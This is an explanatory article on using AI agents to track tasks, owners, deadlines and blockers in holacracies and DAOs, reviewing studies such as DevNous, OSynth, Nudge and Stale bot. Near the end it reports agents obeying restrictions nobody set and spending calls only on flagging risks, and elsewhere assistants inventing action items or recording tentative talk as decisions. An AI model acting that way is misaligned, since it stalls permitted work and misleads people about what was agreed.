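# AI agents as facilitators in holacracies and DAOs: tracking work while people keep the decisions

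## How holacracies and DAOs divide work and decisions

Holacracies and decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) run without a conventional chain of managers. In a holacracy, written rules assign authority to defined roles, and that authority changes only by a set procedure. In a DAO, members vote on shared funds and rules, usually with tokens, and software on a blockchain (a public ledger kept jointly by many computers) carries out some of the results. Holacracy developed in ordinary firms with offices and payrolls, while DAOs developed around cryptocurrency projects and have many members who never meet.

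A manager in a conventional firm decides who does what, what comes first and what gets money. The same manager usually also keeps track of who promised what, when it is due, what is stuck and what the team decided last week. This tracking is coordination upkeep, which means keeping the record of tasks, owners, deadlines, blockers and decisions complete and current. A blocker is anything that stops a task from moving until someone else acts. Holacracies and DAOs have elaborate rules about who decides but less detailed rules about upkeep, which still has to be done.

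AI agents are a new candidate for the facilitator role. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions, such as sending messages or editing records, over several steps. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. It reports that OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. Under the *ASTELD* classification scheme (2026), an agent must keep a memory between sessions, plan in several steps, use outside tools and act without a person approving each step. A chatbot that only answers questions does not meet these requirements, and neither does a calendar reminder, which has no language model.

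A facilitator agent is an AI agent that keeps an organisation's work and meetings in order without authority to make decisions. The builders of any AI agent choose how far it acts alone. They can add an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person to accept or refuse its proposed action. This safeguard depends on how carefully the person checks the proposal, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens it.

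### Holacracy: roles, circles and two kinds of meeting

The software developer Brian Robertson invented holacracy, and *History of Holacracy* dates the first edition of its rulebook, the Holacracy Constitution, to 2009. This description follows version 5.0. Founders or directors who adopt the constitution give up their personal power to run the organisation, and the document becomes what the *Holacracy Glossary* calls "the formal power-holder".

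A role is a defined piece of work with its own authority. It has a purpose and may have domains, things only it controls, such as the company's social media account. Whoever fills the role may make any decision that serves it, unless a rule forbids it. In an interview quoted in *Management Changes at Medium* (Reingold, 2016), Robertson contrasted this with most companies, where he said people rarely know exactly what their authority is. Roles that serve a common purpose form a circle, and circles can sit inside larger circles. A Circle Lead assigns people to roles and sets priorities between them, but does not tell people how to do the work.

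Most roles also have accountabilities, which in holacracy are ongoing activities that colleagues can expect of a role. The *Glossary* gives the example "Building and maintaining the company's website". Outside holacracy, accountability usually means having to explain what you did and bear the consequences, and "answerability" is a better word for that sense. A program can perform an accountability such as publishing the notes of each meeting, but it has no job, money or reputation to lose if the notes are wrong, so the people who gave it the task stay answerable for them.

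In a holacracy, work starts from a tension, a gap that a person notices between how things are and how they could be. The person turns it into either a project, which is an outcome that takes several steps ("Budget report completed"), or a next-action, which they could do straight away. Everyone who fills a role must keep written lists of its projects, its next-actions and the tensions they still mean to deal with, and review those lists regularly.

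On request, a member must share these lists with colleagues, say how one project ranks against another, and give a projection, which is a rough guess at when something will be finished. If a colleague asks about a stalled project, the member must name the next-action or say what they are waiting for. Most of these duties begin only when somebody asks. A projection is not a commitment, and by default a member whose date slips need not tell the person who asked for it. Even an official deadline only raises the work's priority and does not require the member to meet the date no matter what.

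Members make most of their requests to other roles in tactical meetings, which deal with current work. They first confirm their recurring tasks, report their figures and describe progress since the last report. They then build an agenda on the spot and take the items in turn. The person who raised an item can ask another role to take on a project or a next-action.

Governance meetings can only create, amend or remove roles and policies, and hold elections. A member proposes a change that would ease a tension in one of their own roles and gives a real example of the problem. The others ask questions and then react one at a time, after which the proposer may amend the proposal. Anyone may then object by giving reasons why the change would do harm, and the group adopts the proposal without a vote once no objection stands. Meetings have no minimum attendance unless the circle sets one, and a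 member who misses a meeting counts as having had the chance to object.

Each circle elects a Facilitator and a Secretary. The Facilitator is meant to keep the circle's governance and daily practice in line with the Constitution, mainly by running its meetings. The Secretary schedules the circle's required meetings, then records and publishes the outcomes. Both roles carry power. The Facilitator must reject proposals and objections that do not meet the criteria. When two members read a rule differently, either can ask the Secretary for a ruling, which binds everyone unless the Secretary of a wider circle overturns it. So a facilitator agent, despite its name, does not hold the Facilitator role. It can do the Secretary's scheduling and note-taking, but an organisation that appointed it Secretary would also be giving it the power to interpret the rules.

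No core role has a standing duty to follow up on late work. A circle can create a role for that, and some of the work a facilitator agent might do would belong to it.

### One proposal's path through a DAO

In token voting, a member's voting weight depends on how many tokens they hold. The tokens usually trade in public, so anyone can buy governing power anonymously, as Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. Holders who lack the time to follow every proposal can lend their votes to a person or body called a delegate. An AI delegate is software that does the same job. Holders get little help in choosing a delegate. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) describes a popular voting site, Tally, that lets users sort delegates by voting power, by number of backers or at random, but gives them little information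 about whose views match their own.

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions on top of the Ethereum blockchain, has one of the larger DAOs, with a treasury of over $1.3 billion in March 2025. *Arbitrum DAO* (2025), by Entropy Advisors, a firm that works for the organisation, describes the steps a proposal went through at that time. The proposer posts it on a public forum for at least seven days of discussion. It then goes to a "temperature check", a vote held off-chain (outside the blockchain) on a site called Snapshot. This vote lasts a week and passes by simple majority, according to the Arbitrum DAO's *How to submit a DAO Proposal*. The proposer may then adjust the text before the on-chain vote, which is binding and recorded on the blockchain.

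To pass, a proposal needs more than half the votes and a quorum, the minimum amount of voting power that must take part for the result to count. Arbitrum set the quorum at 3% for spending and 5% for changes to its constitution or core software. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *How to submit a DAO proposal*, a proposal to change code should include the code that will run if the vote succeeds. The whole process takes about five weeks when nothing goes wrong, and often much longer.

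Many DAOs hold an approved action in a queue before it takes effect, so that people can check that the code matches what they voted for. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) note that the delay helps only if somebody checks the action and somebody can cancel it.

Most DAOs are less autonomous than their name implies. Polkadot, a large blockchain network, executes a proposal automatically when it passes, but *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) presents this as unusual. Pahari and colleagues examined 48 DAOs, chosen in May 2024 for the size of their treasuries, and found that 24 voted off-chain. Off-chain voting is free for members and draws more of them, but a trusted party then has to carry out the result.

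People also do the routine work around a vote. ENS, the DAO behind a naming service for Ethereum, instructs whoever submits an executable proposal to have someone else check its structure. The submitter then adds a link to the vote at the top of the forum thread, changes the proposal's status in the documentation, messages the delegates and announces the result when voting ends. Delegates at the Arbitrum DAO agreed to start all votes on Thursdays so that none would begin or end on a weekend. Because voting opens three days after a proposal goes up, somebody has to remember to post it on Monday.

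The table sets this beside the other arrangements.

| Upkeep | Firm with managers | Holacracy | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and owners | The manager's list | Each member's own written lists | The proposal text, then whoever receives the money |
| Deadlines | The manager sets and checks them | Rough projections, on request | Voting dates in software or by custom; delivery dates only if the proposal has them |
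| Blockers | The manager asks | The member names them when a colleague asks | Forum threads, with no standing owner |
| Decisions | The manager's notes or minutes | The Secretary's published records | The blockchain for on-chain votes, volunteers or staff for the rest |
| Chasing | The manager | Anyone may, no core role must | The proposer, delegates or paid staff |

### Where the arrangement breaks down

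Participation in DAO votes is very low. Madhwal and colleagues studied 54 DAOs as they stood on 5 October 2026 and found that in the median one, recent votes drew 4.3% of the token supply. An earlier review, *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), cites an average participation rate of 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations. The two DAO figures do not show a decline, because they have different denominators and a token supply can include tokens that nobody can vote with.

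Voting power is also concentrated. In the median DAO of the October 2026 sample, which leaves out DAOs that vote only off-chain, the largest delegate held 41.6% of all delegated votes and the ten largest held 97.8%. One delegate was enough to reach the quorum in 24 of the 38 cases where the researchers could work out the number needed, though that delegate could still lose the vote. Delegation is not the only cause, since token holdings are uneven to begin with. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found that the top ten token holders had more than half the voting power in 39 DAOs, 81.3% of those it surveyed.

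A high quorum, though an obvious remedy, can stop a DAO from making decisions. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) notes that nothing can pass if half of all tokens must take part and only 15% ever do. Madhwal and colleagues found 11 DAOs in a similar position, with a quorum larger than all the voting power that holders had delegated.

Cardano, another blockchain network, has no quorum. Instead, a proposal needs the support of a set share of the voting power that is active and not abstaining, so delegates who don't vote can defeat a proposal there too. In September 2026, a request to refund about 103,000 ada, Cardano's currency, expired with 129 delegates in favour and five against. DRepTalk's *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time* reports that the yes side had 65.2% of the voting power and needed 67%. Yes votes outweighed no votes by more than fifty to one, so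 nearly all of the missing share must have belonged to delegates who didn't vote. Some may have stayed silent on purpose, but reminding the right few people, which is a form of upkeep, might have been enough for the request to pass.

Holacracy draws the opposite complaint, that it asks for too much. The blogging platform Medium adopted it in 2012 and dropped it in March 2016. In a post quoted by Reingold, Medium's head of operations, Andy Doyle, wrote that the system had become "a small but persistent tax" on effectiveness and on people's sense of connection to each other, and that it "was getting in the way of the work". Doyle said that the system had not failed but the company had changed. The Meridian Star's *Why is it so hard to change how we manage ourselves?* (2016) describes regimented meetings and thousands of dollars spent on consultants and on GlassFrog, the holacracy software,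 so a lack of tools was hardly the problem. Nonprofit Quarterly reports similar complaints from elsewhere, that self-management takes time away from the organisation's programmes and that the large number of roles makes it hard to coordinate and set priorities.

In the quoted words, Doyle doesn't specify how much of the tax he describes came from record-keeping and how much from the meetings or the atmosphere. This is also one company's account of its own decision. If record-keeping was a large part, a facilitator agent could plausibly have reduced the burden. It is harder to see how it would have helped people's sense of connection.

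Dropping formal structure also creates problems. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Jo Freeman (1972) looked at women's liberation groups that had rejected leaders and rules on principle, and argued that a group without structure cannot exist. Friends talk between meetings, check decisions with each other first and end up running the group, even without conspiring to. Only insiders know how the group decides, and the group cannot take away power it never gave them. In Freeman's view, formal rules give everyone else a way to challenge these circles of friends, though they do not abolish them.

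Cathy Levine's reply, *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), accepted that Freeman wrote in good faith but called the essay destructive and defended leaderless groups. Holacracy's promoters sided with Freeman, though they may not have had the essay in mind. *Holding the Question*, an early article introducing the system in Integral Leadership Review, warns that an implicit power structure will emerge where no explicit one exists.

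Freeman recommends that groups assign jobs openly, because jobs that people take on by default don't get done dependably. Those with authority should be answerable to the people who chose them. Freeman also recommends sharing information with everyone as often as possible, because a few people who share news among themselves are already forming the group's opinion without it. An AI agent that holds the only complete record of an organisation's work, and chooses what to pass on, could have much the same influence as those few people, even with no ambitions of its own.

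### An invented cooperative

A hypothetical software cooperative has 30 members in five circles: product, infrastructure, client projects, finance and membership. It has 200 open tasks and spends its treasury by member vote. Freeman thought a group could manage without formal structure if it had about five people, or ten to fifteen if it split into overlapping subgroups, so the cooperative is well past that size.

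Each member owns six or seven tasks on average, few enough to remember, but nobody can remember all 200. If one person spent three minutes a week on each task, finding out whether it had progressed and what was holding it up, the checking alone would take ten hours. The members could give this work to a facilitator agent under a written mandate, which states what they have authorised it to do on their behalf. The mandate might let the agent read the task lists, message the owners and update the record, while leaving decisions about roles, priorities and the treasury to the members.

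## Turning conversation into tasks with owners

Most tasks in the invented cooperative start as a remark. Suppose a member of the client projects circle writes in the chat, "The invoice export drops the last row again. Someone should fix that before the call on the 14th." The message contains a piece of work and a date but no owner, because nobody has agreed to do anything yet. A facilitator agent that turns it into an entry in the record goes through roughly six steps:

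1. The message arrives, with the sender's name and the time.
2. The agent classifies it as a new task, news about an existing task or ordinary talk.
3. The agent drafts a task with an outcome ("the invoice export includes every row"), an owner if there is one, and a date.
4. It looks for a role whose accountabilities cover the work.
5. A person accepts, corrects or refuses the draft.
6. The record changes.

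### How DevNous handles a message

*DevNous* (Doropoulos, Vologiannidis and Magnisalis, 2025) describes a prototype that does most of this for a software team, though it assigns work to people and doesn't represent roles. It reads the team's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and keeps the tasks on Trello, where each task is a card on a shared board.

The system's state consists of the task backlog (B), the recent conversation (H) and the active workflow (W), which is any exchange the agent has started but not finished, such as a half-drafted task. A policy π takes the state and the next message m and returns an action, a = π((B, H, W), m). The agent can take five actions: create a task, continue a workflow, update what it knows about an existing task without replying, generate a summary, or do nothing.

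The state matters because the same words can call for different actions. "Yes, go ahead" completes a task if the agent has just asked someone to confirm a draft. If one colleague says it to another while arranging lunch, the agent should ignore it.

A root agent receives every message and sends it to a classifier, which returns a category, an action, a confidence score and a short explanation. The root agent then passes new tasks to a task creator and requests for a daily report to a summary generator. These sub-agents can pass work only back to the root agent, and each has only the tools it needs for its job.

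The task creator is instructed to infer a task's title, description, priority, labels and assignee (the team member who should do the work) from the conversation, and to ask for anything it can't infer. It may guess optional details, but it must check the draft with a user before it creates the card and posts a link to it.

The instructions do not specify which user confirms a task. The member who complained about the invoice export could confirm one assigned to somebody else, and the owner might first learn of it from the finished card. The card also has no field for a due date, so the 14th would be recorded only if the agent put it in the description.

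### What the DevNous test measured

Real team chats are hard to obtain for privacy reasons, so Doropoulos and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, play the team. It wrote eight conversations of 20 turns each, reacting to DevNous's replies. Human annotators then labelled each of the 160 turns with the right category and action. A few turns needed more than one category-action pair, which made 169 pairs in all.

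Exact match accuracy counts a turn as correct only if the system produced every right pair and no extra ones. DevNous managed this in 81.3% of turns, or 130 of 160. The second measure, F1, gives partial credit:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct pairs, FP the number of pairs the system produced wrongly, and FN the number it missed. DevNous scored 0.845 out of a possible 1. Both measures apply only to the choice of what to do next, not to the finished card, so a turn could count as perfect even if the card named the wrong owner.

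At 81.3% accuracy per turn, errors add up over a conversation. If they are independent, the chance of getting ten turns in a row right is 0.813¹⁰, or about 13%. Real errors probably cluster, because one misunderstanding can spoil the turns that follow it. With clustering, more ten-turn stretches would be free of errors and the rest would contain more errors each, but the average would still be nearly two errors in every ten turns.

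DevNous also made more errors when silently updating existing tasks than when finding new ones. The published precision and recall imply that it found 16 of the 18 new tasks, with one false alarm, but that only about 37 of its 50 silent updates were correct. It tended to log comments like "Ugh, this bug is tricky" as progress on the bug. Its builders had prompted it to capture as much as possible. They could prompt it to be more cautious, but it would then miss some real updates.

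A person confirms each new task before DevNous adds it to the board, but nobody confirms silent updates when the agent makes them. Members can first catch mistakes in those updates at the end of the day, when the agent shows each of them a summary to correct. The confirmation step therefore covers only new tasks, which the agent already handles well.

People in real workplaces have run into similar trouble. Participants in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) liked some of what a chat agent did, such as moving a long exchange in a 1,500-person channel into a side thread. But it took jokes and sarcasm literally and mistook brainstorming for conflict. When it proposed a meeting to one group, a participant said "we're doing fine discussing right here in the chat".

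Splitting the work between sub-agents helped DevNous. In a harder version of the test, which presented each turn separately, it got 70.0% of turns right, compared with 55.0% for a single agent with the same tools and model (Gemini 2.5 Flash). In one error, the single agent answered a question about ordering lunch by writing that it wasn't hungry. The split design also scored higher with the three other models tested.

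Newer models have overtaken all four, so the same system built today would probably score higher. But a stronger model isn't necessarily better at staying quiet. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse than the cheaper Flash, and in one conversation it congratulated a new parent, against its instructions.

There is little other evidence to compare with this test. In *A systematic review of generative AI usage for IT project management*, Anghel and Cioara (2026) reviewed 30 studies, most of which relied on OpenAI's GPT models and carefully worded prompts. They judged the research still exploratory.

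### Finding the owner and the date in a meeting

Chat messages carry their sender's name, but in a recorded meeting the agent must first work out who is speaking, and an error can put the wrong name on a task. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They work at Otter.ai, which makes a meeting notetaker. They generated fictional organisations with emails, slides and synthetic speech so that they knew the right owner of every task, then tested two sets of models on 238 of these organisations' meetings.

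| What the system received | Right owner, OpenAI models | Right owner, Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of the meeting | 48.5% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus its own notes on earlier meetings | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| The same, plus names, roles, emails, slides and voice samples | 69.0% | 63.0% |

The scores are comparable only within each column, because the OpenAI score gives credit for part of a name and the Gemini score requires an exact match. In both columns, an agent's own old notes hardly help, since they repeat its old mistakes. The OpenAI system called Devon Ashby "Bevan" and then, when given its earlier notes, "Devin". It got the name right only when it had a list of the people in the organisation.

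On a smaller set of 50 meetings, Porada and colleagues tested the written material and the voice samples separately and together. The OpenAI system scored 52.4% with neither, 69.8% with voice samples alone, 75.2% with written material alone and 79.2% with both. A cooperative that already keeps a list of members and roles could therefore get most of the benefit without collecting voice samples.

Even with everything supplied, the system got roughly three owners in ten wrong on the main test. Real meetings may be harder, because the fictional emails and documents contained no typing errors, and Porada and colleagues do not claim that their figures carry over to natural recordings. In one case the system, working from audio alone, gave a task due on Friday to "Ryan", though nobody in the meeting had that name. Members would notice an invented name sooner than a task assigned to the wrong colleague.

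Deadlines have had less attention than owners. The OSynth test instructions called for a description and an assignee but no date. The nearest measure is the share of spoken numbers and dates transcribed correctly, which was 88.3% for the OpenAI system and 97.5% for the Gemini system with the full set of materials.

Even with a correct transcript, the agent still has to decide what a date means. In one of the fictional meetings, a manager asks when Devon, who isn't there, will have something to review. An engineer replies, "End of week realistically." In a holacracy this would be a projection at best, and Devon did not make it. If the agent created a card that read "Devon, due Friday," it would be recording a colleague's guess as Devon's deadline.

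### Which errors do the most harm

Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, looked for the mistakes that meeting assistants make when people question them about a meeting. Their program used 20 transcripts of product design, research and parliamentary meetings. It asked questions a participant might ask, noted where the assistant failed and then concentrated on similar questions. It found 1,049 failures across three OpenAI models. The table gives three types of failure that would damage a task record, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

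| Failure | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement credited to the wrong speaker | 102 | 47 | 19 |
| Tentative talk reported as a decision | 65 | 61 | 15 |
| Invented or over-specified action item | 52 | 29 | 28 |

Each model answered about 3,400 questions, but the program searched for weak spots, so these counts do not give error rates for ordinary use. A language model graded the answers, and on a separate test set, about 15% of the answers it flagged were acceptable according to three other model judges. With those cautions, the strongest model made far fewer mistakes about speakers and decisions than the other two, but invented action items about as often as GPT-4.1.

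Stalled progress here is worrying because an invented promise does more damage than a missed one. If the agent misses a task, the cooperative is roughly where it would have been without an agent, at least while members still keep their own lists. If the agent invents one, a member has to prove they never agreed to it, and until they do, colleagues may plan around the work and the agent may send reminders about it.

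Naming the wrong owner for a task can be worse than leaving the field blank, because a blank field shows everyone that the task still needs somebody. If the wrong person is named, that person may never look, and the person who should do the work sees it assigned to somebody else. DevNous's card and the OSynth instructions both allow a task without an owner, and an agent should probably use that option much more often than a helpful assistant tends to.

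When an agent records a tentative idea as a decision, people who missed the discussion may act on it. Holacracies and DAOs have some protection because their formal decisions are also recorded elsewhere. The agent could mark something as decided only if it can link to the vote or the Secretary's record, and file everything else as discussion. That wouldn't cover the many small decisions people make within their own roles, which may appear only in a chat message.

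Silence is harder to record correctly because its meaning depends on the setting. In a holacracy's governance meeting, saying nothing lets a proposal pass. A chat thread has no such rule, so if the agent proposes an owner there and nobody replies for two days, the members may agree or may not have read the message.

People can also accept a decision aloud without agreeing with it. In a worked example in *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a product lead named Alice makes a decision that is hers to make, and her colleague Bob accepts it without withdrawing his argument against it. The example records the matter as resolved with dissent, along with Bob's reasons and the conditions for reopening the question. Recording only "agreed" would have lost those details and left the cooperative with no reminder to revisit the decision if Bob turned out to be right.

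### Matching a task to a role

When a task has no owner, explicit roles let the agent look for one instead of guessing. In the invoice example, it can search the accountabilities of every role in the cooperative. If one of them is "Maintaining the billing tools", the agent can send the draft to whoever fills that role and ask whether they will take it on. If two roles fit, it can ask both. If none fits, the gap is a tension that a member can bring to a governance meeting, and the agent should not pick the least busy person instead.

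A research software centre at the University of Washington applies a similar idea without holacracy. *Aleena* (Dani, Garcia Jurado Suarez and colleagues, 2026) describes the centre's agent, which turns transcripts that people choose to upload into draft issues on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code and tasks. The agent tags a researcher if a change affects the science, an engineer if it affects the software's packaging, and both if it affects both. People then accept, edit or reject each draft.

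The centre has begun using Aleena on live projects but has not yet published results. It plans to count how many drafts people keep, edit or close unused, and how often they correct the owner named in a draft. These figures would measure the quality of task records better than accuracy per turn does, although the acceptance rate would also be high if people approved drafts without reading them.

The available accounts of holacracies come from vendors and practitioners, and none includes accuracy measurements. GlassFrog's *Turning Complaints Into Proposals with Frogbot AI* promotes FrogBot, an assistant the company opened to general use in August 2024 (GlassFrog, 2024). The company reports that employees new to self-management resist writing proposals, often because they feel they need a solution before they can raise a problem. In its example, an employee complains, "Who feeds the penguins?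 They are getting too fat". FrogBot searches the organisation for related accountabilities and drafts a new role, Penguin Care Coordinator, with a purpose, accountabilities and domains. The employee can circulate the draft or take it to a governance meeting.

This would plausibly help someone who has never written a proposal, but it also shows how a draft can settle a question too early. Fat penguins suggest that somebody already feeds them, perhaps several people who don't know about each other. If those people talked, they might solve the problem without a new role. But a colleague who receives a finished draft is more likely to discuss its wording than to ask whether anyone needs the role.

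The other account is about a role that already existed, that of finance reporter at Corporate Rebels, a company that studies and promotes self-management and sells courses on it. Co-founder Pim de Morree (2026) writes in *Automate repetitive tasks with AI* that he held the role, disliked it and was not good at it. The company keeps its roles in Nestr, a tool for role-based organisations, and he connected Claude to it within an hour. To set it up, he had to specify what the role does, what inputs it needs, what it produces and where the result should go. Claude now drafts the monthly report, asks him to check it and posts it for the team.

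De Morree estimates that the job takes him five minutes instead of two hours. He does not say how many errors he has found in the drafts, or whether five minutes is enough to find them. But his explanation for the easy setup is convincing. The company had already written down what a finance reporter does so that people could work without a boss, and that description also served as instructions for an agent.

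Handing work to an agent in this way can make it unclear who holds the role. GlassFrog now lists people as "Actors", a category planned to include AI agents in future, and its records of who fills each role allow for either a person or an agent. In a holacracy, an agent listed as the finance reporter would gain that role's authority, while an agent drafting reports for a human finance reporter would not.

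Corporate Rebels' *Ethical AI and Self-Organization* recommends that AI tools make suggestions rather than decide independently. If an organisation does let a tool act alone, it says the tool should work within a role whose human holders are accountable for the results. The software does not guarantee these limits. According to Nestr, its connector lets an assistant search, create and update entries, so members have to set the limits themselves. In the cooperative, the mandate could let the agent propose an owner for the invoice task but require it to leave the owner field blank until that person accepts.

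## Finding blocked work and following up

Suppose the member who maintains the billing tools accepts the invoice task on the 3rd, with the client call still set for the 14th. A week later the card hasn't changed. The facilitator agent has to work out whether the task is stuck and, if it is, whom to ask.

The agent first estimates when the task should have moved, perhaps from the due date, the owner's own projection or the time similar tasks took. It then checks for recent activity, because the owner may have worked on the export without touching the card. If it finds none, it traces what the task is waiting on. The owner might need an example of a faulty invoice, which a colleague in client projects has not yet requested from the client. Only the colleague can unblock the task, so the agent should message them, either privately or publicly. It records any answer, and if none comes, it asks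 again or escalates to someone else who could get the task moving.

Members can report blockers themselves, and the daily summary that Doropoulos and colleagues designed for DevNous has a field for this. If nobody reports a blocker, the agent has to infer it from silence.

### Microsoft's reminders for overdue reviews

The best measurements of this loop come from software teams using a system that predates today's AI agents. Programmers at Microsoft propose a change to shared code by opening a pull request, which colleagues review before the change goes in. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that reminds whoever is holding up an overdue pull request.

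Nudge has three components:

- **Lifetime prediction** estimates how long a pull request should stay open, from details such as the day of the week, the author's past speed and the number of required reviewers.
- **Activity detection** looks for new code, comments or changes of status once that time has passed, and holds the reminder back if it finds any from the last 24 hours.
- **Actor identification** works out whose turn it is. If the author hasn't dealt with all the reviewers' comments, it picks the author. If the author has, and nobody has approved the change, it picks the reviewers.

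Nudge then posts a comment that names the person, who also gets an email. It sends at most one reminder per pull request.

Maddila and colleagues ran a randomised trial on 12,356 overdue pull requests in 147 repositories (stores of project code). Each pull request got no reminder, a reminder based on prediction alone, or a reminder from the full system.

| Arrangement | Pull requests | Average time open | Rated positive | Rated negative |
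|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 3,856 | 197.2 hours | – | – |
| Prediction only | 4,117 | 112.6 hours | 44% | 50% |
| Full system | 4,383 | 77.7 hours | 73% | 20% |

The full system cut the average time by 61%. Prediction alone produced about 70% of that saving, but half of its reminders got a negative rating. One recipient complained, "It is not me who is blocking this but the reviewer". Of 119 negative reactions to an early version, the researchers traced 86 to reminders that ignored recent activity. Checking for activity and finding the right person therefore made the reminders much more acceptable.

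The ratings are weaker evidence than the times. Recipients gave a positive rating by marking the reminder "resolved", which is also how people at Microsoft normally close a comment, so some of the 73% may only have been closing it. The times are limited too, because the trial did not measure whether people reviewed less carefully after a reminder. In 2021 Microsoft extended Nudge to 8,000 repositories, where 71.5% of 210,000 reminders got a positive rating, but that roll-out had no comparison group.

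Meta (2022) built a similar tool, Nudgebot, and reported much smaller effects. Average review time fell by 7%, and the share of changes that waited more than three days fell by 12%. The 7% covers all changes, including the many that never needed a reminder, while Microsoft's 61% covers only overdue ones. Meta also tracked how long reviewers spent looking at each change, to catch people approving code without reading it.

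Both companies have managers, who may eventually follow up with an employee who ignores a reminder. The effect could be weaker in a holacracy or a DAO, but nobody has run a comparable trial in either.

### Choosing the moment, the person and the channel

A cooperative with 200 tasks has too little history to train a prediction model, and it probably doesn't need one. Nudge's predictions were off by 32.6 hours on average, compared with 36.4 hours for assuming that every pull request takes the average time. Chen, Rigby and Nagappan (2022), in *Understanding Why We Cannot Model How Long a Code Review Will Take*, tried to predict review times at Meta and concluded that they couldn't, so Nudgebot uses a fixed waiting time. Their survey found that reviews start to feel slow after about 24 hours. They suggested sending reminders near the start of the workday, and earlier on Fridays so that work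 doesn't wait all weekend.

Maddila and colleagues object that a fixed limit is too short for complex work and too long for simple work. The cooperative could address this by asking owners for a check-in date when they accept a task.

Finding the right person to follow up with takes more care. Maddila and colleagues examined 200 pull requests that had been open for at least two weeks, and 130 were waiting for their authors rather than their reviewers. In 49 of those, the reviewers had already approved the change and the author only had to merge it.

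Addressing one person instead of a group also helps. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports a randomised trial at Meta on code changes assigned only to a team, where each member can assume that another will do the review. Naming one person cut review time by 11.6%, with no sign of rushed reviews.

There is less evidence on whether reminders should be public or private. Nudge posts a comment that everyone on the pull request can see, while Nudgebot sends a chat message with a "Remind Me Later" button, and neither trial compared the two approaches. A private message is the safer first step because a mistaken public reminder can embarrass someone who has done nothing wrong. A public message makes more sense when the agent can't tell who is able to help.

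The agent should also stop sending reminders at some point. *Code review nudges to help you stay on track* (2023), from Swarmia, a company that sells tools to software teams, describes a schedule that sends one reminder as the agreed time approaches, one two days after it and one four days after it, then stops. According to DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, Meta's team let people opt out and grouped its messages after a first trial with 15 teams.

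### Bots that close inactive work

Some tools close inactive tasks without identifying who is blocking them. Stale bot, which GitHub released in 2017, labels a pull request as stale after a set number of days without activity and posts a warning. If the pull request stays inactive for a further period, the bot closes it.

In *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development*, Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2023) followed 20 large open-source projects for a year before and a year after they adopted Stale Bot, and compared the second year with a continuation of the earlier trend. In the first month, the projects closed 15% more pull requests than the trend predicted, as the bot cleared the backlog. Over the whole year, they merged 24% fewer than predicted and had 14% fewer active contributors each month. The number of merged pull requests still grew, but more slowly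 than before. Merged pull requests got their first review 21% sooner than predicted.

Stale bot may not have caused all of this, since projects change other things too. One of the 20 had altered its automated testing less than a month earlier. But the pattern of who got the warnings suggests that the bot contributed. In all 20 projects, the warnings went to people with fewer earlier contributions, and in 19 these people had waited longer for replies. In 14 projects, the affected work had also gone through more revisions than other work. A newcomer could make every change the reviewers asked for, wait weeks for them to look again, and then get a warning about inactivity, whereas Nudge would have reminded the reviewers.

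How often the bot stepped in depended mainly on its settings, not on the size of the backlog. Solana, a blockchain project with about 28 open pull requests, marked work as stale after an average of 15 days. NixOS had more than 2,000 open pull requests, waited 180 days and never let the bot close anything. So the cooperative's members should choose these limits themselves and write them into the mandate. The agent should not close a task just because it is inactive, since members who feel dismissed can leave, as open-source contributors can.

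Shi and Gong (2026), in *When Bots Join the Team*, report more positive results from 2,991 GitHub projects, observed for two years before and after each adopted its first bot. They counted "conflict cascades", in which contributors keep overwriting lines someone else has just changed. The rate fell from 0.642 per contributor per month of activity in the year before adoption to 0.229 in the year after. A score for how consistently the same people kept working together rose from 0.224 to 0.400. Projects whose bots addressed specific people also had fewer conflicts.

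The study had no comparison group of projects without bots. Conflict was rising before adoption, so projects may have adopted bots when conflict was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. Shi and Gong respond that conflict fell below its earlier level and that other measures shifted in the same month, but they still describe their results as associations rather than effects. Only 2% of the projects had adopted a communication bot, the kind that greets newcomers or closes stale discussions. Most of the rest used bots for technical chores such as updating software components. The study didn't test reminders directly, and the bots followed fixed rules instead of using language models.

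### What language models add

Nudge can detect that a reviewer hasn't approved a change, but not that the reviewer is waiting for advice from a lawyer. A language model can find that out by reading the discussion. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill on 1,000 artificial workplace cases. In each case, one problem was hidden among roughly 80 emails, calendar entries and documents. The model had to find the evidence, identify who or what was causing the delay and choose one of about 25 actions, such as reminding a colleague or escalating to management. The best models of October 2025 scored 40%.

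A year later, *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on work closer to follow-up. The agents acted as personal assistants over 60 simulated days of insurance, housing, work and family matters. They had to notice problems themselves and deal with them before a deadline. The six systems succeeded in 23.6% to 61.6% of cases, and Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, did best.

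In 49.5% of the failures, the agent had all the key facts in time but still did not finish the job. Often it missed a chance to follow up or retry, or it obeyed a restriction that nobody had set. One agent took a rejected request to mean that it must wait for another document, saved that as a note and was still waiting days later. More activity did not reliably help. Qwen made 12,553 tool calls and completed 206 of 576 cases, while Fable made 8,049 calls and completed 208. About 44% of Qwen's extra calls only reported risks or set up more monitoring.

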